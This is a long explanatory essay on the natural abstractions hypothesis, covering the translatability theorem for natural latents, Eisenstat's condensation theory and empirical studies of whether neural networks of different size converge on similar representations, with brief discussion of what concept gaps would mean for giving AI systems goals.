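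One reply from statistical physics is that the choice is partly objective. Given what an observer can measure, there is a single best way to group the states so that the current group predicts the next one without any record of the past, so two observers with the same instruments should agree. But observers with different instruments may arrive at different summaries that are both correct, so this reply doesn't rule out a gap between the doctor and the neighbour.

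### How similar do the agents have to be?

*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the claim of convergence, arguing that agents share concepts almost entirely because the agents themselves are alike. It illustrates this with a game played on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. An agent moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the square beneath it. Suppose the agent scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each square and colour, 72 in all, while a program that has to be short can manage with four rules if it uses the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

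If the scoring instead rewards white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle, a short program would probably use the concepts "rim" and "middle". The two programs receive the same grid and have the same memory, but neither needs the other's concepts. The essay concludes that we should expect agents to converge only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. With so many conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical agents have identical concepts.

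Wentworth answered in the comments that only the surroundings have to be similar. Agents with different senses can still converge, although they need more capability. Humans cannot see radio waves or infrared light, for example, but came to use concepts of both as their abilities grew. He agreed that the hypothesis would be false if agents with different goals and constraints failed to converge even when their circumstances rewarded general-purpose abilities and they acquired those abilities. The grid programs are too narrow to meet this condition. Wentworth expects narrow or weak agents to use only some of the natural abstractions, but he does not expect a continuum of agents with slightly different concepts.

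Wentworth expects general agents to converge because, he argues, an agent has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly without enormous amounts of computation. Reasoning in full physical detail can be correct but takes too much computation, while using a concept that doesn't match the world saves computation but produces wrong predictions. Another commenter added that if both grid programs played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves, and all four regions would become useful to both.

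This defence makes the hypothesis testable, but it is less useful for a weaker agent whose abilities stay fixed. If the stronger agent's goal depends on a concept outside the weaker agent's subset, the weaker agent may have to become more capable before it can use that concept. A concept that takes little computation to use may also be hard to discover, as in the parity example. One critic has therefore urged researchers to work out which abstractions a learner can find, and how much data and computation it would need.

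Limited memory also lets goals influence concepts. An agent that cannot tell every strain apart must choose which to group together. If it cares about how long people are ill, it should group strains by duration, and if it cares about treatment, it should group them by which drug works. Both groupings are efficient, but they may be quite different.

### Convergence from shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that many learners converge but offers a more modest explanation, modeled on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both need to move quickly through water. But the shared shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look nothing like sharks.

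On this account, learners converge on similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures. Some pressures are nearly universal. For example, all computation uses resources, so agents benefit from compressing what they know. An exact physical description of an apple would take about 10^25 quantities, but describing it as an object takes only a handful, such as its position and momentum. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and the concept of an object. Aliens that lived at a similar scale to ours would probably also have the concepts of container and obstacle, and those that studied human data would learn the concepts of chair, money and promise.

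The essay disagrees with Wentworth mainly about what happens when conditions change. Its main example is work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels normal photographs as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make it identify an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required consistent answers across them. Changes that fooled these classifiers usually made sense to people. For instance, the change that made a classifier label a cloud as a mountain added a dark outline and turned the white of the cloud into snow. So how closely the classifiers matched human vision depended partly on how the researchers had built them. Wentworth could reply that image classifiers are narrow systems and he expects convergence only from general ones.

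A different objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that the hypothesis becomes weaker and less interesting if convergence requires much more than the pressures to predict well and save resources, which apply to almost every agent. Evidence that similar systems agree can't show whether these pressures are enough, because similar systems would be expected to agree either way. A useful test would compare agents that share a world but differ in their data, design or goals. Such agents are hard to find among current language models, which learn largely from human writing.

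The disagreement affects how far people can rely on an AI system's concept of goodness. In *Dialogue*, an online debate about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, one participant argues that leading language models came to grasp goodness between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no longer merely mirror human values. If so, the concept might survive in much stronger systems. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that human and AI concepts of goodness could agree in most ordinary cases but diverge when a system optimises hard for its own version. The essay leaves open which of these is true.

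### Alien ontologies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, has described an AI system's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth suggests that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes from this point. He gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. Wentworth thinks that if it is right, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI system. In that case, people could not give the system a goal in human terms or rely on it to follow instructions as they meant them.

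Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the phrase suggests. He said he would not be surprised if an AI system had a distinct concept of electrons, and he expected larger differences in concepts that depend on an agent's own actions or inner workings. He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current methods could reliably direct an AI system towards any intended goal, even if a good translation existed.

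Wentworth illustrates how the hypothesis could fail with a thought experiment about an AI system that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, the basic quantities of modern particle physics. The system's model contains people, because it simulates every particle in them, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. Anyone giving it a goal about people would have to specify that goal in terms of quantum fields.

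An objector replied that such a capable system could adopt human concepts when it needed them, as a physicist can solve a mechanics problem without using relativity. Wentworth answered that the system would have no reason to. To hold a conversation, it could simulate the outcome of each sound it might make, then choose the sound with the best result. It could pass an exam by simulating the examiner, without considering what the questions meant.

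Even if the system otherwise behaves as well as one that understands people, its missing concepts matter when it has to act on a goal such as "run this company in a way that people would accept". The system can predict people's reactions while they are present, but when nobody is there to react, it must rely on whatever stand-in for human acceptance it learned in training, which might differ from what people would actually accept. The objector thought this was an ordinary problem of applying old lessons to new situations, and that someone could always remain present. But supervision would help only where the supervisors could understand what they were being asked to accept.

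The gap would be as one-sided as that between the doctor and the neighbour. The system could calculate whether a tree was still standing, but a person who examined its model would find only field values. Wentworth does not expect a real system to work this way, because it would need far too much computation. The thought experiment therefore illustrates what failure would mean better than it shows that failure is likely.

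Another participant in the discussion expects powerful AI systems to converge with one another but not with humans. This view is consistent with Wentworth's claim that capable learners find similar summaries, but not with his claim that people use those same summaries. The participant did not argue for it in detail, but one possible reason is a difference in capacity. A large AI system might easily use a summary with a thousand dimensions, which would be useless to a person who can keep only a few things in mind. Strong systems might then easily understand one another's goals, while people could not understand them. Wentworth also expects strong systems to have concepts that people lack, but he expects them to be able to use human concepts as well. The rival view is that they would mostly replace human concepts with their own.

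## What do the theorems on shared concepts prove when the agents are unequal?

Arguments about what capable agents tend to do cannot settle whether a strong system would keep human concepts or replace them. Wentworth and Lorell instead proved a theorem that identifies which concepts one agent can be sure of expressing in terms of another's, without knowing what the other's concepts are. Capability does not appear in the theorem, so whether it helps a weaker agent depends on which of its assumptions still hold when one agent predicts better, remembers more or computes faster than the other.

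### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns two agents who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model covers at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, and contains latents that explain them. In the bacteria example, X₁ is how long Alice's cough lasts, and X₂ is how long it lasts in a colleague who catches it from her. Strain A still causes a short cough and strain B a long one, so the two durations always match, and the doctor uses the strain to explain why.

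A latent M mediates between the observables if they are independent for anyone who knows M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

M then accounts for all the information that one observable gives about the other. The strain is a mediator because someone who knows it learns nothing more about the colleague's cough from watching Alice's.

A latent R is redundant if each observable is enough to work it out alone, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that:

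R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The strain is also redundant, since it can be inferred from either duration alone. A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be inferred from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and chunks far apart share no other information.

Most real latents meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once an agent knows M. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about R that remains after an agent has seen only one observable, whichever leaves more uncertainty.

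### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The main step is to prove that if M mediates between two observables and R is redundant across them, then M determines R. Roughly, the observables can share information only through M, and they share R, so M must contain R.

The exact case has a short proof. Once the value of M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂. Both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) equal R, so R is independent of itself. This is possible only if R has a single possible value for that value of M. M therefore determines R.

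In the approximate case, some uncertainty about R can remain after an agent learns M, but it has a limit:

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a biased coin. An observer who thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely flips the coin 1,000 times to get X₁, then another 1,000 times to get X₂. M is the bias, and R is the median of X₁, which for a coin is the side that came up more often.

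The mediation error is zero, because the batches are independent for anyone who knows the bias. The first batch gives R exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, but the two can differ if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. This covers about 6 per cent of the possible biases, and in those cases the median is nearly a toss-up, worth about one bit. The average uncertainty should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. (The true limit is 0.058, since only one of the two batches leaves any doubt.)

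### The translatability theorem

Suppose that the doctor and the neighbour make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each uses latents that mediate between them. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the neighbour's latents are guaranteed to determine the doctor's latent, whichever mediating latents the neighbour uses, if and only if the doctor's latent is natural.

The "if" part follows from the previous result. A natural latent is redundant and the neighbour's latents mediate, so the neighbour's latents determine the natural latent.

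The "only if" part depends on the theorem letting the neighbour use any mediator. X₁ itself is a mediator, because once someone knows X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. X₂ is also a mediator, for the same reason. So the neighbour might have no theory of illness and just remember how long Alice coughed, or how long the colleague did. A guarantee that covers both cases requires each duration to determine the doctor's latent on its own, which is the redundancy condition. Since the doctor's latent is already a mediator, it must then be natural.

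If both agents have natural latents over the same observables, and agree on how to divide those observables into X₁ and X₂, then each latent determines the other. The theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world.

### When the stronger agent predicts better

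The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which fails wherever one of them predicts better. Suppose the neighbour knows that half of all coughs are long but has never noticed that when one person catches a cough from another, both coughs last equally long. For two such people, the neighbour gives each of the four combinations of short and long coughs a probability of one quarter, while the doctor gives one half to each of the two matching combinations. The two lengths are independent in the neighbour's model, so it needs no latent to explain them and the theorem guarantees nothing.

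A neighbour who has noticed the pattern makes the same predictions as the doctor about pairs of coughs. Any explanation the neighbour has for the pattern must then contain the doctor's distinction between the strains, even if the neighbour has never heard of bacteria and calls the strains "the long sickness" and "the short sickness".

The agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so the doctor may know far more than the neighbour about everything else. But this also limits the guarantee. Healthy carriers have no coughs to time, so agreement about coughs doesn't help the neighbour represent which of them carry strain B.

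Small disagreements do limited damage. A lemma in the appendix to Wentworth and Lorell's paper shows that if a model is close to the truth, any independence in the model also holds approximately in reality. Together with the bound above, this gives a rule for unequal agents. Suppose the doctor's predictions are correct and the neighbour's fall short by δ bits for each pair of observations (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the cost of using the wrong probabilities). If N is the doctor's natural latent and the neighbour's latent M mediates exactly in the neighbour's own model, then:

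H(N | M) ≤ δ + 2ε_red

The neighbour who missed the pattern loses exactly one bit in predicting each pair, and lacks one bit of information, which is the strain. An agent that predicts the shared observables almost as well as a stronger agent can therefore lack only a little of the information in the stronger agent's natural latents, on average.

The average loss can be small even when the missing concept matters a great deal. Suppose a third strain causes one cough in 10,000, and that cough lasts three months. A neighbour who knew how common such coughs were, but not that they spread from person to person, would lose only about 0.0015 bits per pair. Hardly any test of the neighbour's predictions would reveal the gap. But if the doctor's goal were to wipe out that strain, the neighbour would lack the one concept that defines the goal.

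### Which agent benefits from the guarantee

The neighbour can recover a doctor's concept only if the concept is natural and the neighbour's own latents explain all the dependence between the observables. An agent with little memory may not meet the second condition.

Suppose the observer in the coin example can store only one bit about each batch and records which side came up more often. By a rough calculation from the same probabilities, the numbers of heads in the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The majority side accounts for about 0.94 of them, leaving almost 3 bits unexplained, so the observer's summary is not a mediator and the bound allows a large gap. A stronger agent might want to use only coins that land heads at least 70 per cent of the time, but the observer could not tell such a coin from one that lands heads 55 per cent of the time.

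The theorem is more useful for helping a stronger agent understand a weaker one than the reverse. Both conditions for a natural latent concern the agent's own model, so the weaker agent can check them without access to the stronger agent's model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to ensure that their concepts carry over to future theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and uses a natural latent to connect them, any new theory that explains the same connection must contain that latent in some form. It is much harder for the weaker agent to check whether a stronger agent's latent is natural, because that requires access to the stronger agent's model.

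### When no natural latent exists

Two observables have an exact natural latent only if some function of one always equals some function of the other, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Many pairs of related observables don't meet this condition.

Suppose the strains are less predictable, so that Alice's cough and her colleague's match in length only three times out of four. Only a constant function of one duration always equals a function of the other. A constant can't explain the correlation between the coughs, so there is no exact natural latent. The strain still explains the correlation, but one cough is no longer enough to identify the strain.

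Larger groups can restore the natural latent. If the observables are two households of twenty people, all infected with the same strain, the majority in either household almost certainly reveals which strain it is. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for a die of unknown bias, where their bounds are much better for two batches of 500 rolls than for 1,000 separate rolls. An agent that can compare only single cases may therefore have no natural latent where an agent with longer records has one.

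Everyday concepts often fail the redundancy condition too, since an agent can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. A looser condition would require only that an agent can recover the concept from the remaining parts when any one is removed, but this seems too weak, since people can recognise a dog from far fewer parts. Researchers are still looking for a condition between these two.

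### When the translation is too hard to compute

In the theorem, "M determines N" means only that each value of M goes with one value of N. The theorem doesn't account for the time needed to work out which value, and that may be more time than any agent has.

AES is a standard cipher. In counter mode, it uses a secret key to encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, turning each into 128 bits that look random. Suppose someone picks a 128-bit key at random and uses it to produce two 512-bit strings, X₁ from the numbers 0 to 3 and X₂ from the numbers 4 to 7.

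The key is a mediator because it completely determines both strings, so once the key is known, neither string gives any more information about the other. There are 2^128 possible keys but 2^512 possible strings of this length. If AES scatters its outputs as evenly as it appears to, the chance that any two keys produce the same X₁ is less than one in 10^77. The key is therefore also redundant, since either string alone identifies it, and this makes it a natural latent with practically no error. The strings have 128 bits of Shannon mutual information.

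An observer who has both strings but not the key cannot use any of this. The best known attacks are hardly faster than trying every key, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys a second. As far as cryptographers know, no feasible test can distinguish the two strings from 1,024 coin tosses.

The theorem's result depends on what the observer knows about where the strings came from. An observer who thinks they came from coin tosses predicts them 896 bits worse than an agent who knows how they were generated. The assumption of equal predictions therefore fails badly, although no experiment the observer could carry out would show it.

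An observer who knows the method but not the key meets every assumption, since the theorem treats agents as ideal reasoners who have already worked out the consequences of what they know. This observer can remember X₁, which is a mediator, so the theorem correctly implies that the observer's latent determines the key. Yet the observer cannot work out whether the last bit of the key is 0 or 1. If another agent wanted that bit to be 1, the observer would have all the information needed to judge whether it had succeeded, but no feasible way to do so. As in the parity example, someone could remove the gap by telling the observer the key, which is only 16 bytes long.

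The proof relies on the fact that functions of independent quantities are also independent, and this step fails for limited agents. The strings only look independent to the observer, and apparent independence doesn't carry over to functions the observer cannot compute, such as the one that extracts the key.

If f₁ and f₂ are both easy to compute, the argument can be repaired. Suppose the observer's model passes every feasible test against the data. One such test is to compute f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) and check whether they agree. They always agree in reality, so they must almost always agree in the model, and the model's latents must then determine the shared value. But the observer may never think of this test, since a function can be easy to compute but hard to find, as a parity is.

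Ciphers are an extreme case because people design them to hide the key. The temperature of a gas is easy to estimate from any part of it, and most latents probably fall between the two in difficulty. The theorem doesn't establish how hard a given latent is to estimate, which is why a critic of Wentworth's research asked for more engagement with learning theory, the study of what learners can find and how much data and computation they need.

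The theorem doesn't limit the size of a latent either. Wentworth's example is the genetic sequence that trees of one species share. Each tree carries a copy, so the sequence is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but it is far too long for anyone to hold in mind. He argues that people can still recognise that such a summary exists, refer to it and work out some of its properties. But someone who can do all this might still be unable to tell whether a change to the sequence met another agent's goal.

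### Does condensation relax these assumptions?

Sam Eisenstat published a related theory, condensation, in 2025. A natural latent is a single summary of what several observables have in common, whereas condensation divides knowledge into many latents, each relevant to some of the observables. The theory's claim, as *Elementary condensation* summarizes it, is roughly that there is a right answer about which concepts are in a body of data, and that agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it.

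Abram Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks find the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. If questions about fluids and questions about animal populations both need differential equations, putting the equations in one notebook with both tags lets a clerk fetch them once for a visitor who asks both questions, instead of fetching a separate copy for each subject.

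In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents and the answers are "given variables". These play the part of the observables, although they need not be directly observable. For any set of questions, the score adds up the information in each relevant notebook, not counting anything already in the notebooks with broader tags:

score = sum of H(notebook | broader notebooks) ≥ H(answers)

A system of notebooks is a perfect condensation if the two sides are equal for every set of questions, so that clerks never fetch anything unnecessary. *Condensation and relevance* calls the resulting property local relevance, meaning that a typical question needs only a small part of what the system stores. Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond, in the sense that each notebook, together with all the broader ones, contains the same information as its counterpart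 in the other system. The equivalence of natural latents is the special case in which a single shared notebook holds everything the answers have in common.

Condensation relaxes the requirement that a single latent capture all the shared information. The doctor could have one latent for the strain, another for the hospital where several patients caught it and another for the season, each connected to a different set of patients. This is closer to how people use concepts. New latents also don't have to be definable in terms of the variables an agent starts with, so the theory allows an agent to learn something its old vocabulary could not express.

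Perfect condensation requires each latent to be recoverable from any one of the variables it bears on. Eisenstat's 2026 survey, *Research directions in condensation*, describes a looser version, almost perfect condensation, in which an agent may need a large enough group of variables to recover a latent. Two agents' latents can then correspond more loosely too. Unless different latents bear on clearly different groups of variables, it follows at most that a small set of one agent's latents approximately determines each latent of the other.

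Eisenstat illustrates this with a random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step. Two agents might each summarise the path by recording its position at certain times, but choose different times. No entry in one record matches an entry in the other, but a few entries from one are enough to estimate any entry in the other fairly well. Similarly, a stronger agent's concept could correspond to a few of a weaker agent's concepts combined, even if the weaker agent has no single word for it. Eisenstat says that researchers need better examples to see how widely such results apply. In his own worked example of almost perfect condensation, each observation combines the rolls of several dice of unknown bias.

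A good condensation does not always exist. Suppose there are three questions, each about one bit. Two of the bits are random, and the third is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no notebook can hold information that two questions share. Answering all three questions therefore takes three one-bit notebooks, although two bits are enough to determine every answer. These three bits have no natural latent either.

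The probabilistic version also requires the agents to share a probability distribution over the given variables. Eisenstat is developing another version that measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, so the agents need the same data but not the same probabilities. This would relax the assumption that fails most obviously for unequal agents. But finding the shortest program can be impossible, and the measure doesn't account for how long the program takes to run.

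According to Demski's review, condensation "completely ignores computational cost". The clerks can follow any instructions perfectly, and only the amount of text they fetch counts. The AES example therefore has the same outcome as before. A single 128-bit notebook containing the key would be a perfect condensation of the two strings, but an observer who could not find the key would need two 512-bit notebooks. The correspondence theorem requires both agents to have condensed the data well, so it does not apply to this observer.

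## Do neural networks of different size and ability learn the same representations?

The theorems on natural latents and condensation apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, and the mathematics can't establish how often real learners meet them. Neural networks are the easiest learners to check, because researchers can record everything that happens inside them. A network processes an input in successive stages called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, or vector. These vectors are the network's representations of the input. Similar representations across capable networks would be some evidence for the natural abstractions hypothesis. For concept gaps, it also matters whether the representations in weak networks resemble those in strong ones.

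### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors number by number. One network may use 1,000 numbers for each input and another 4,000, and even networks of the same size store information in different positions. The usual measures therefore compare how each network relates the inputs to one another.

Mutual nearest neighbours is the simpler measure. A researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and, for each input, lists the k other inputs whose vectors are closest to its own in each network. The input's score is the share of the k neighbours on both lists, and the overall score is the average over all inputs. The overall score is 1 if the lists always match, and for two unrelated networks it is k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

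Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, near or far. For each network, the researcher fills in a table with a row and a column for every input. Each entry is the inner product of two vectors, which is large when they are long and point the same way. The researcher then centres each table by adjusting its entries so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the centred tables, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, then:

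CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ × ⟨L, L⟩)

The result is 1 if the tables are the same up to a constant factor, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The two measures can give very different scores. Suppose two networks represent each of six pictures by a single number. The first puts a cat at 0, a dog at 1, a car at 10, a lorry at 11, a violin at 20 and a cello at 21. The second swaps the animals and the vehicles, putting the car at 0, the lorry at 1, the cat at 10 and the dog at 11. Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the first measure gives a perfect score for k = 1. CKA, which for single numbers equals the squared correlation, is only 0.25 because the groups are arranged differently.

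### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough learner should recover what casts them. The hypothesis is close to Wentworth's convergence claim, but it concerns whole representations rather than individual concepts.

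Their first experiment compared 78 vision models. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image classification tasks each could do well, and measured mutual nearest neighbours within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. The models that could do more tasks agreed more with one another.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten nearest images in a vision model's representation and the ten nearest captions in a language model's, then counted how many matched. Agreement was higher for better language models and for better vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, which means that even the best pairs of models shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten. That is about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers. Huh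 and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and large networks tend to find simple solutions. A large network is also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, while two small networks may settle on different approximations to it. This last reason implies that a small network may not learn the same representation as a large one.

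Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for idealised learners that predict which observations occur together. Such a learner's measure of similarity between two observations approaches the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. If each image and each sentence corresponds to exactly one event in the world, both kinds of data have the same statistics, so a learner trained on images and one trained on sentences end up with the same similarities. But the proof assumes that neither kind of data loses any information. A photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. When Huh and colleagues used longer captions, the agreement between vision and language models rose.

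### Do weak models agree with strong ones?

The average scores in the vision experiment compare only models within the same group, so they don't answer this question directly. Huh and colleagues also mapped all 78 models by the agreement between every pair. The strong models form a tight cluster, while the weak ones are more spread out, which they summarize as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". Most of the 78 models were small networks trained on different image collections, many of them synthetic, so some were probably weak because of their training data rather than their size.

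The comparison of images with captions does include unequal pairs, and a strong vision model agreed less with a weak language model than with a strong one. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information shared by the inputs and the capacity of each model limit agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found something like this limit between language models and networks that process video. Agreement rose with the size of the language model when the video network was large, but stayed low when the video network was small, whatever the size of the language model.

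So the evidence suggests that strong networks' representations resemble each other more than they resemble those of weak networks. This fits Wentworth's view that weaker agents have only some of the natural abstractions, but it also fits the view that they have different ones. A low average similarity score could mean either that the weaker network lacks a few of the stronger network's concepts or that it sorts things into different concepts.

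### How much of the similarity is chance?

Untrained networks can score highly on CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' representations are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and reports that training lowered the average CKA between models from 0.864 to 0.612. The untrained models had random parameters, so their similarity came from their shared design.

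Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which size alone raises similarity scores. Longer vectors leave more room for accidental matches, so the chance level of CKA grows with vector length relative to the number of inputs. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on vector length. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing more pairs raises the best score that would occur by chance.

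To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each image had the wrong one, recalculated the best score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. They set the threshold t at the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. A real score s then becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.25.

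Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. In a further test, the models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

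Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA is highest in layers whose vectors vary in many independent directions. One such layer can set the threshold for a whole network, even if the best real match is between other layers. Suppose that a larger network scores 0.45 where the smaller one scored 0.40, but one of its layers raises the threshold to 0.35. The corrected score falls from 0.25 to 0.15, although the uncorrected score rose.

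The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models for the four model families tested. A correlation of 1 means that every larger model scored higher, and −1 means that every larger model scored lower.

| Family of language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
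| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The chance level grew at least as fast as the score in the first three families, but more slowly in Pythia, where the trend remained after correction. When Shi and colleagues instead corrected the score at a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement is still an open question. This seems right, though LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend.

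Shi and colleagues also found that, in one case, even the trend that both sides accept depended on how the vectors were prepared. Huh and colleagues had trimmed unusually large values and rescaled each vector to the same length before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped the trimming for the BLOOMZ models, the trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours.

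### Coarse and fine agreement

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) had already objected that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours compares nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA compares all inputs and depends on distances. They proposed a measure that covers all inputs but ignores exact distances. They found each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This overlap generally rose with model size, even after the correction for chance.

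You and colleagues then gave each shared link less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length. When a link with a 10 per cent difference in length still received about 91 per cent of the credit, the tree score kept 83 per cent of its value. When the same difference received 39 per cent, the score kept 35 per cent. Some of this fall is automatic, because a stricter rule can only lower the score. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. They conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart those things are.

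Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about the whole set. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those the two trees shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but there was no clear trend with model size.

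Comparing models on a larger collection of inputs tests finer distinctions. Among 1,000 varied pictures, a spaniel's nearest neighbours may be any dogs, but among a million they will probably be other spaniels. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison of images and captions with about a million pairs and found that the advantage of better language models became much weaker. Shi and colleagues agree that scores fall as collections grow, and attribute at least part of the fall to the finer comparison. In their test, the typical score for a vision and a language model fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The score expected by chance fell faster, so the typical score rose from about twice chance to about 14 times chance.

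Scores fell faster when the two networks were more different. They hardly fell for language models that differed only in their random starting numbers, and they fell more slowly for pairs of vision models than for a vision model paired with a language model. So networks with the same design and data agreed on fine distinctions as well as coarse ones, but the agreement between less similar networks was mostly coarse. This makes it hard to use these results to rule out concept gaps, which can lie in the fine distinctions. The doctor and the neighbour, for example, would agree that a cough resembles a cold more than a broken leg, and differ only over two kinds of cough.

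### Networks that predict what happens next

Most of these comparisons use still images and captions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested networks that predict how a scene will change after an action, which is closer to what an agent needs. Each system had a fixed vision network that turned images into vectors and a predictor that learned to forecast the next vectors. The predictors shared a design, but the vision networks differed. The researchers trained the systems on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and pushing an object into place. They used the predictor from one of the best systems, which had a small vision network called DINOv2-S, as the reference for comparison.

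Two systems with vision networks trained by quite different methods, SigLIP and MAE, became more like this reference on most tasks during training. Early in training, the predictors usually agreed less than the vision networks did, and their agreement often rose again later, so the similarity between predictors didn't come only from the vision networks. Li and colleagues also joined the first layers of one predictor to the last layers of another through a small trained adapter, and several pairs of good systems still planned well.

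The only system with a ResNet, an older design of vision network, showed no clear convergence. It was also the weakest system on four of the five tasks, and succeeded at pushing objects only 26 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the reference. Either its design or its low ability could explain the lack of clear convergence, and the experiment can't separate the two. The maze results suggest that ability isn't the main factor. The ResNet system succeeded there 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three systems with larger DINOv2 networks, yet those three were the most similar to the reference.

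### Do single features reappear?

To identify which concepts two networks share, researchers need to break the networks' representations into parts, because a similarity score for whole representations doesn't identify them. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the vectors from one layer of a model. It learns to rebuild each vector from only a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. For example, a feature that is active only when a text mentions bridges may be the model's concept of a bridge.

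Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same layer of the same language model, Llama 3 8B, and changed nothing but those weights. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between autoencoders. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable results, but the instability appeared across several models and datasets.

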